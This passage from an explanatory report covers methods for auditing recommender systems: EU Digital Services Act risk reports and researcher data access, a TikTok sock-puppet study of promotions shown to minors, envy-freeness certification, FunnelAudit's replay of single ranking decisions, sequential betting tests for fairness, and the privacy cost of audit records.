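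|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The platform | Every year |
| Independent audit | An outside auditor | Every year |
| Public data, such as posts | The platform, when a researcher applies to it | On request |
| Non-public data | The platform, after a national regulator approves the researcher | On request |

The risk assessments cover "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to elections, minors and fundamental rights. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) lists effects on non-discrimination among them, so unfair recommendations could count as a systemic risk. But the Act sets no numerical limit on disparities in exposure, unlike Meta's housing settlement.

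The 2026 risk reports were still coming out at the start of December. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that the reports don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe. Auditors can still be critical, as Pornhub's was when it rejected the company's reasons for again refusing to introduce age checks across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

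A yearly report is also a poor way to follow a feed that can change within 200 videos. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) write in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, an audit of advertising, that the official auditors mostly use methods from financial reporting and IT controls, which suit systems that change little. An auditor who only checks a company's records, like Meta's external reviewer, can miss what users see.

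### Ads to minors that the ban doesn't cover

The Act bans platforms from using profiling to choose ads for people they know to be minors. Its definition of an ad covers only content that someone pays the platform to promote. The ban therefore applies if a cosmetics company pays TikTok to show a video, but if the company pays an influencer to praise a lipstick, TikTok can recommend the video to a 16-year-old because she likes make-up.

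Solarova and colleagues tested the effect of this gap in December 2025. They paired accounts aged 16 or 17 with accounts aged 20 or 21 that had the same gender and interest. All the accounts appeared to be in Germany. Each account spent a day searching for its interest, then watched TikTok for an hour a day for ten days. The researchers used an AI model to find the ads and classify them by type, and human checks agreed with the model on the type about 90% of the time.

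The table shows how many ads matched each account's interest. The percentages in brackets are the shares of ads on the same topic seen by accounts of the same age group with other interests.

| Interest and age | Ads that TikTok was paid to show | Other promotions |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 1 of 21 (29%) | 136 of 148 (6%) |
| Beauty, 21 | 2 of 6 (17%) | 154 of 240 (4%) |
| Fitness, 17 | None shown | 40 of 45 (5%) |
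| Fitness, 20 | 58 of 301 (9%) | 214 of 233 (25%) |
| Gaming, 16 | 3 of 7 (10%) | 41 of 44 (0%) |
| Gaming, 21 | 49 of 208 (9%) | 82 of 93 (1%) |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok formally complies with the ban. The evidence for this is thin, because TikTok showed the three minors' accounts only 28 paid ads, and the gaming account's ads matched its interest at a higher rate than the comparison figure. There is much stronger evidence that TikTok personalised other promotions. Of the 237 it showed to the minors' accounts, 217 matched the accounts' interests and only 14 were labelled as commercial.

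The paper reports that this personalisation was five to eight times as strong as in adults' paid ads, but this ratio compares different kinds of content. For the same kind of promotion, the match exceeded the comparison figure by 84 to 93 percentage points for minors and by 60 to 87 points for adults. Each combination of age and interest had only one account, so all 148 promotions in the first row come from a single feed. Since the accounts liked videos about their interest, their feeds would have filled with such videos, including promotional ones, even if TikTok's algorithm ignored whether a video was commercial.

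That last point doesn't remove the gap, because a minor sees personalised advertising either way. Solarova and colleagues propose defining ads by their commercial purpose and extending the ban to everything that fits this definition. They also want the yearly audits to include tests with sock-puppet accounts, which would let an auditor observe the feed instead of relying on the platform's description of it.

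### Data access in late 2026

Platform data could show some of what sock-puppet accounts can't, such as how real users react and how much exposure each creator gets. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, but a national regulator must vet them before it requests non-public data on their behalf. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, does this vetting for TikTok, whose EU base is in Ireland.

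Access to public data depends heavily on the company. Snurblog, Bruns's research blog, cites a tracker of researchers' own reports in which X rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three quarters. Pecher and colleagues used automated accounts, which break TikTok's terms of service, and argue that the Act's public-data provision permits this for research on systemic risks. But the provision concerns risks in the EU and their accounts browsed through US servers, so it's unclear how far it protects the researchers.

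Applications for non-public data opened on 29 October 2025. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the earliest, which requested TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. After about 80 working days, the regulator rejected it for failing five of seven conditions. The applicants hadn't sufficiently justified the data and time periods they wanted, and had submitted some documents in the wrong language. The applicants accept much of the blame and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure, with help from their university's lawyers and data-security staff.

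Researchers had submitted 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Regulators had approved none as of 16 September, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller.

Approval wouldn't guarantee a long study. According to the law firm Matheson, a platform can ask for changes to a request, which can lead to mediation, and researchers can lose access at any time. Each application also covers only one platform, and researchers have to specify data they have never seen. The Act requires platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Bruns describes these as superficial so far, so a researcher who wants to follow creators' exposure over a year may not know whether TikTok keeps a usable record of it.

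## Auditing with the platform's cooperation: live experiments and replayed decisions

Sock-puppet accounts have no tastes, so they can't show whether a real person would have preferred a different feed. A platform can find out by showing real users other recommendations and recording how they react. It can also rerun an old decision with part of the system switched off. The kind of data access EU law provides would not be enough for the live test, because the auditor has to change what people see.

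### Would anyone prefer someone else's recommendations?

Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, propose a live audit of envy-freeness. A system is envy-free if no user would do noticeably better with another user's recommendations:

*u*ₘ(πₙ) ≤ *u*ₘ(πₘ) + ε for every pair of users *m* and *n*

Here πₙ is the policy that picks user *n*'s recommendations, *u*ₘ is the average benefit to user *m*, and ε is a small tolerance. Suppose Ana plays 60% of the songs a service recommends to her but would play 70% of those it recommends to Ben. With ε = 0.05, the system is not envy-free.

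The test compares how satisfied Ana is with two sets of songs. It does not compare her satisfaction to Ben's. It also lets people with different tastes get different recommendations. Forcing everyone to be equally satisfied, by contrast, can do harm. In a simulation by Do and colleagues, a strong penalty for unequal satisfaction lowered total satisfaction by 10% on Last.fm data and 5% on MovieLens data, and left 61% and 13% of users envious, respectively.

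However, a service that shows everyone the same hits is envy-free, even if it serves people with unusual tastes badly. This is why the simplest recommender in the simulations produced no envy. A service can also be envy-free and still have the kind of gap that Yoo and colleagues measured. For example, women may get worse recommendations than men but not envy them, because the men's lists would suit the women even less.

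Fairness to providers can itself create envy. Take two record labels with two songs each, and suppose each label's exposure to a user must be proportional to the relevance of its songs to that user. The numbers come from an example by Do and colleagues:

| | Label X, song 1 | Label X, song 2 | Label Y, song 3 | Label Y, song 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to Ana | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Relevance to Ben | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 |

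Label Y has 60% of the relevance to Ana, so the best the service can do is play song 3 for her 60% of the time and song 1 40% of the time, for an average of 0.88. Ben gets song 1 60% of the time and song 3 40% of the time, and his average is also 0.88. If they swapped recommendations, each would average 0.92.

### How the audit works

Nobody knows how Ana would react to Ben's songs until she hears some. Choosing whose recommendations to try on her is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines who can learn about each machine's payouts only by playing it. In the audit, each "arm" is another user's policy, and Ana's own policy is the baseline.

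The algorithm, OCEF (Online Certification of Envy-Freeness), keeps a range of plausible values for how well each policy suits Ana. It repeats these steps:

1. Choose another user whose policy is still under consideration.
2. Show Ana a recommendation from that policy, unless this might breach the limit on harm or the estimate for her own policy is less precise than the others. In those cases, show her one of her own.
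3. Record her reaction and update the range.
4. Drop any policy that is clearly no more than ε better than her own.
5. Report envy if some policy is clearly better than her own, or no envy if none are left.

With ε = 0.05, the ranges might look like this partway through:

| Policy | Plausible share of songs Ana would play | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 58–62% | Baseline |
| Ben's | 64–72% | Report envy, because 64% is above 62% |
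| Carla's | 50–61% | Drop, because 61% is below 58% + 5% |
| David's | 57–66% | Keep testing |

Ben's policy alone is enough to end the audit. If a policy is better than Ana's by less than ε, either verdict counts as correct. Without this leeway, the audit could go on indefinitely if a difference were almost exactly ε.

The limit on harm requires Ana's average benefit to stay at or above (1 − α) times what her own recommendations would have given her, at every point in the audit. Suppose she would play 60% of the songs recommended to her but 30% of those recommended to other users. With α = 0.05, her average must be at least 57%, so at most one in ten of the songs she is shown can come from other users' recommendations. Because these percentages are unknown in advance, the algorithm uses cautious estimates.

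### From one user to the whole service

Comparing every user with every other would be impossible on a large service, so Do and colleagues relax the standard. They require at least 90% of users to be free of widespread envy, meaning that no more than 10% of other users' policies would suit them better by more than ε. For 95% confidence, the audit has to test 41 randomly chosen users against 75 randomly chosen policies each. If more than 10% of users had widespread envy, a random sample of 41 would have about a 1.3% chance of including none of them.

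These numbers don't depend on the size of the service, so the audit is practical, but its certificate gives only weak assurance for minorities. If 2% of users speak a language that the recommender handles badly, and all of them are envious, there is a 44% chance that the sample contains none of them. Do and colleagues also define envy between groups, but only for groups whose members have similar tastes and get similar recommendations.

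With the chosen level of confidence, OCEF provably gives a correct verdict and respects the limit on harm. The tests used Last.fm and MovieLens data, with a model filling in what each user would like. When the system was envy-free, the audit made recommendations slightly worse, and a looser limit on harm increased the loss. When there was envy, the audit improved recommendations for the envious users because it showed them lists they preferred.

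In smaller tests with ten arms, a moderately strict limit often gave the fastest audit, because showing users more of their own recommendations makes the baseline more precise and so speeds up every comparison. A very strict limit slowed the audit because it left too few chances to try other recommendations.

All these reactions came from simulated users whose tastes never changed. A real audit could take months. If the limit on harm is loose, each comparison needs about 1/gap² recommendations, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If another policy suits Ana exactly as well as her own and ε is 0.05, the relevant gap is 0.05, so the comparison takes about 400 recommendations. Seventy-five such comparisons take about 30,000, and the omitted factors would probably add to that. Someone who sees 100 recommendations a day would be in the audit for about 300 days.

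### When tastes or the system change

The proofs assume that tastes and policies stay fixed during the audit. Do and colleagues consider this reasonable if significant changes take weeks, but the calculation above suggests an audit could last much longer. Even a quick audit certifies only the policies it tested. After the next retraining, Ana and Ben both have new policies, and the old verdict may not apply to them.

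The audit can also change Ana's recommendation policy and her taste. If the service trains on her reactions to Ben's songs, her policy starts to resemble his. The operator could keep those reactions out of the training data, but Ana may still have come to like Ben's music.

A live experiment on Facebook shows how much an unrecorded change can matter. During the 2020 US election, academics tested changes to the feeds of consenting users. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that Meta could reject their designs only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor the findings. In one experiment, Guess and colleagues compared the usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first, and found that the usual feed contained 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources.

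But Meta made 63 temporary changes to the usual feed during the experiment to limit election misinformation, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Using other Facebook data, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. The two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and their dates don't match exactly, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other. Still, the experiment's result may reflect an emergency version of the feed that Meta later withdrew. Platforms don't register changes to their algorithms in advance, as the experiment's researchers did with their plans, and the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect.

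### Replaying one disputed decision

A certificate of envy-freeness doesn't explain why a particular film was missing from a particular list. The cause may be an interaction between several parts of the system. For this reason, Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Models to Systems* that auditors should examine the whole system instead of one model at a time.

*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for single decisions. Its test system finds candidates through nine different routes, such as picking popular items or items liked by similar users. Each route nominates up to 200 items. The system combines them, and a ranking model picks the top ten.

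The audit begins with an "accountability contract" that specifies the disputed item and list, the components under review, who is responsible for each component, and the one change the auditor may make to it, usually switching it off. The program then reruns the decision under every combination of settings, recomputing all later stages each time. Nine on-off switches give 512 combinations. One version of the system has a tenth switch, for the rule limiting how many items each route can contribute, which brings the total to 1,024.

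Suppose a film appears in a list because two routes each nominated it. Switching off either route leaves the film in place, so an auditor who tested one component at a time would conclude that neither mattered. FunnelAudit switches off one route, confirms that the film is still there, and then switches off the other. The film disappears, so the second route is responsible, and the same reasoning applies to the first. A route's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before switching off that route removes the film. Here *k* is 1, so each route's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

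Routes can also be responsible for leaving an item out. In one case from the MovieLens data, *Mary Poppins* ranked 15th and missed the top ten. One route had never nominated the film, and switching off that route alone made no difference. Switching off three other routes still left the film out, but switching off this one as well moved it up to sixth place, because the route had been boosting competing films. Its degree of responsibility is 1/4.

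### What 258,809 replays found

Li and colleagues applied the audit to 258,809 pairs of a user and an item that the user later chose, rated highly or reviewed. They tried three methods of combining the nominations. The table shows results for the method used in the *Mary Poppins* example, which scores items by their positions in all the routes' lists.

| | MovieLens | Amazon beauty products | Online shop |
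|---|---|---|---|
| User–item pairs | 174,888 | 11,564 | 72,357 |
| Exclusions with at least one responsible component | 6.6% | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| Findings of responsibility | 146,590 | 4,934 | 25,424 |
| Findings that a one-at-a-time test misses | 95.7% | 95.1% | 96.8% |

Across all three designs, testing one component at a time missed 92.55% to 99.64% of the findings, mainly because another route often has the same effect as the one the auditor switches off. Testing 128 random combinations for each component recovered 71% to 94% of the findings, depending on the data and design.

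Every item in the top ten had at least one responsible component, because switching off all the routes empties the list. Exclusions matter more to a musician or seller with a complaint, but the audit usually found no component responsible for them. Across the three designs, 90% to 98% of excluded items stayed out under every permitted setting. The ranking model may have been the cause, since the audit reran it but never changed it.

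Whoever writes the contract therefore has great influence over the audit's result. A platform could get a clean result by leaving out its most questionable component. *Auditing Recommender Systems*, published by a think tank called interface, warns of such "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to make their practices look legitimate. A regulator would need to choose the components, or at least be able to add some.

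Finding a component responsible doesn't mean that switching it off will fix the problem, either. In the *Mary Poppins* case, the operator could switch off the route and the film would still be missing. An engineer could reasonably object that a component shouldn't count as responsible if it had no effect in the system as it actually ran. The degree of 1/4 partly addresses this objection, but it depends on how many other changes are needed, not on how realistic they are.

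### From one list to a year of lists

FunnelAudit covers one request per user, so it can't yet explain why a creator received little exposure over a year. Its definition of responsibility could also apply to a disputed total, such as "fewer than 10,000 impressions in June", and the program would check which switches changed that total. If each switch kept the same setting all month, 30 daily lists for one user would take 30 × 512 = 15,360 reruns. Letting the settings differ from day to day would give 2²⁷⁰ combinations.

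The feedback loop is a harder problem. If a changed list on 1 June had included the creator, users' clicks on that creator's items would have changed the lists from 2 June onwards, but the log doesn't contain those clicks. A replay could hold users' behaviour fixed, which ignores the loop, or predict it with a simulator, which reintroduces the errors Ungruh and colleagues found in simulated listeners. Replay is therefore most reliable for a single list or a short period in which the system doesn't learn from new reactions.

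The number of components is also a limit. With 30 switches, a single list would have more than a billion combinations to test. Testing a random sample of them would help, but failing to find a responsible component in the sample doesn't prove that there is none. Li and colleagues also assume that the same inputs always produce the same list, but many of the fair ranking methods described earlier choose partly at random.

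### Fifty-two tests a year

An auditor who wants to follow a system over time has to test it repeatedly, and ordinary statistical tests don't allow for that. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a fair system. If the auditor runs it every week on new, independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

With monthly tests it is 46%.

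Repeatedly testing a dataset as it grows causes a similar problem, although the results are no longer independent. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, report that constant checking can more than double the false-alarm rate within 10,000 observations. With unlimited data, someone who keeps testing until a result is significant is certain to get one eventually.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests, so that each uses a level of about 0.1%. This keeps the overall risk below 5%, but each weekly test then needs much stronger evidence, and the auditor has to fix the number of tests in advance.

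Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use a test that stays valid however often the auditor looks. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the system is unfair. Each time the auditor observes one person from group A and one from group B, the gambler's money changes as follows:

new amount = old amount × (1 + λ × (score for A − score for B))

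The scores lie between 0 and 1, and the gambler sets λ before seeing them. If both groups have the same average score, no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 1/20, or 5%, so the auditor can check after every observation and raise the alarm when the amount reaches 20.

Suppose A's lists always score 0.6 and B's always score 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the money grows by 10% with each pair and passes 20 after 32 pairs. Real scores vary, so a real test would take longer. Halving the gap between A and B makes the test take roughly four times as long.

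In experiments with credit, census and insurance data, the betting test kept false alarms at or below the chosen level and usually detected unfairness sooner than ordinary tests corrected for repetition. It also detected a switch from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps, without restarting. This is useful when the operator retrains a recommender often, because starting a new 5% test after every monthly update could again raise the yearly risk of a false alarm to 46%. But the test is guaranteed to detect a gap eventually only if the gap persists, so it may miss one that opens and closes quickly.

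Companies already use related methods to compare versions of their websites. A commercial testing service adopted Johari and colleagues' method in 2015, and *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes another at Adobe. OCEF's ranges also stay valid however often they are checked, so it can check for envy after every recommendation.

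### What the betting test assumes

Fairness audits often have to monitor many groups at once. With 20 groups, the standard correction raises the alarm only when one group's gambler reaches 400 instead of 20. If all 20 gamblers have 1.2 units, each is far below 400, but the product of their amounts is 38, which is enough for an alarm. Multiplication works badly when only one group has a problem, because the other groups can shrink the product. If one gambler has 400 and the other 19 have 0.8 each, the product is less than 6. In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) combine averaging and multiplication in a test that is about as fast as the standard one when few groups are affected and faster when many are.

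These tests also need new people for each comparison. If the auditor keeps comparing the same man and the same woman, the gambler will profit from the difference between those two individuals, even if men and women fare equally on average.

The basic betting test also does not measure amortised fairness, because it assumes that a fair system has no average gap at any step. An auditor using it could therefore mistake FairCo's corrections of earlier shortfalls for unfairness.

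If the platform has recorded every impression, an auditor can check last month's totals by addition alone. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) shows that an auditor can monitor fairness over a finite series of outcomes without assumptions about how the environment behaves, but not over an infinite one. The auditor needs statistical tests when they have only a sample, or want to know whether the system tends to be unfair rather than just whether it was unfair last month.

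### The records an audit needs, and their privacy cost

The different audits need different records, and most of these reveal something about users:

| Record | What an auditor can do with it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every list shown, with positions and times | Add up exposure over any window | Interests, including health or politics |
| Users' reactions and departures | Measure quality and see who has left | Habits and daily routines |
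| Each route's candidates and all settings | Replay a disputed decision | A user's history, and trade secrets |
| Model versions and dates of changes | Separate changes in the system from changes in taste | Mainly trade secrets |
| Random choices and their probabilities | Reproduce a list and correct for uneven sampling | Little by itself |
| Group membership | Compare groups | Sex, race or other sensitive traits |

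Some of these records overlap with what a fair policy needs to remember, but a policy can work with running totals, while an auditor may need the individual events. In FunnelAudit, nine routes with 200 nominations each produce as many as 1,800 entries for a list of only ten items. The platform could recompute the entries later instead of storing them, but only if it kept the old models and the user's history as it stood at the time.

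Replaying past decisions conflicts with deleting old data, because nobody can replay a person's lists once the platform has erased their history. FunnelAudit attaches digital fingerprints of the inputs to each verdict, which can show that a stored record hasn't changed but can't restore a deleted one. A platform could keep full records for a short period or for a random sample of users, and keep only totals otherwise. It would then have to refuse replay requests for older disputes.

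The live audit creates a privacy problem, because Ana may learn something about Ben if she sees recommendations meant for him, particularly if she knows they are his. Hiding his identity would help, but in a small community, a list full of advice about a rare illness could still identify him. Do and colleagues leave this problem, and the ethics of experimenting on users, to the auditor.

Giving the auditor only totals, as Meta did with Guidehouse, protects users better but limits what the auditor can check. Cryptography can partly resolve this tradeoff. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes zero-knowledge audits, in which a company proves that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the model. The method suits occasional audits better than constant checks on a busy service. It also can't show that the data were complete, so a platform that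 never logged some of its lists could still produce a valid proof about the rest.
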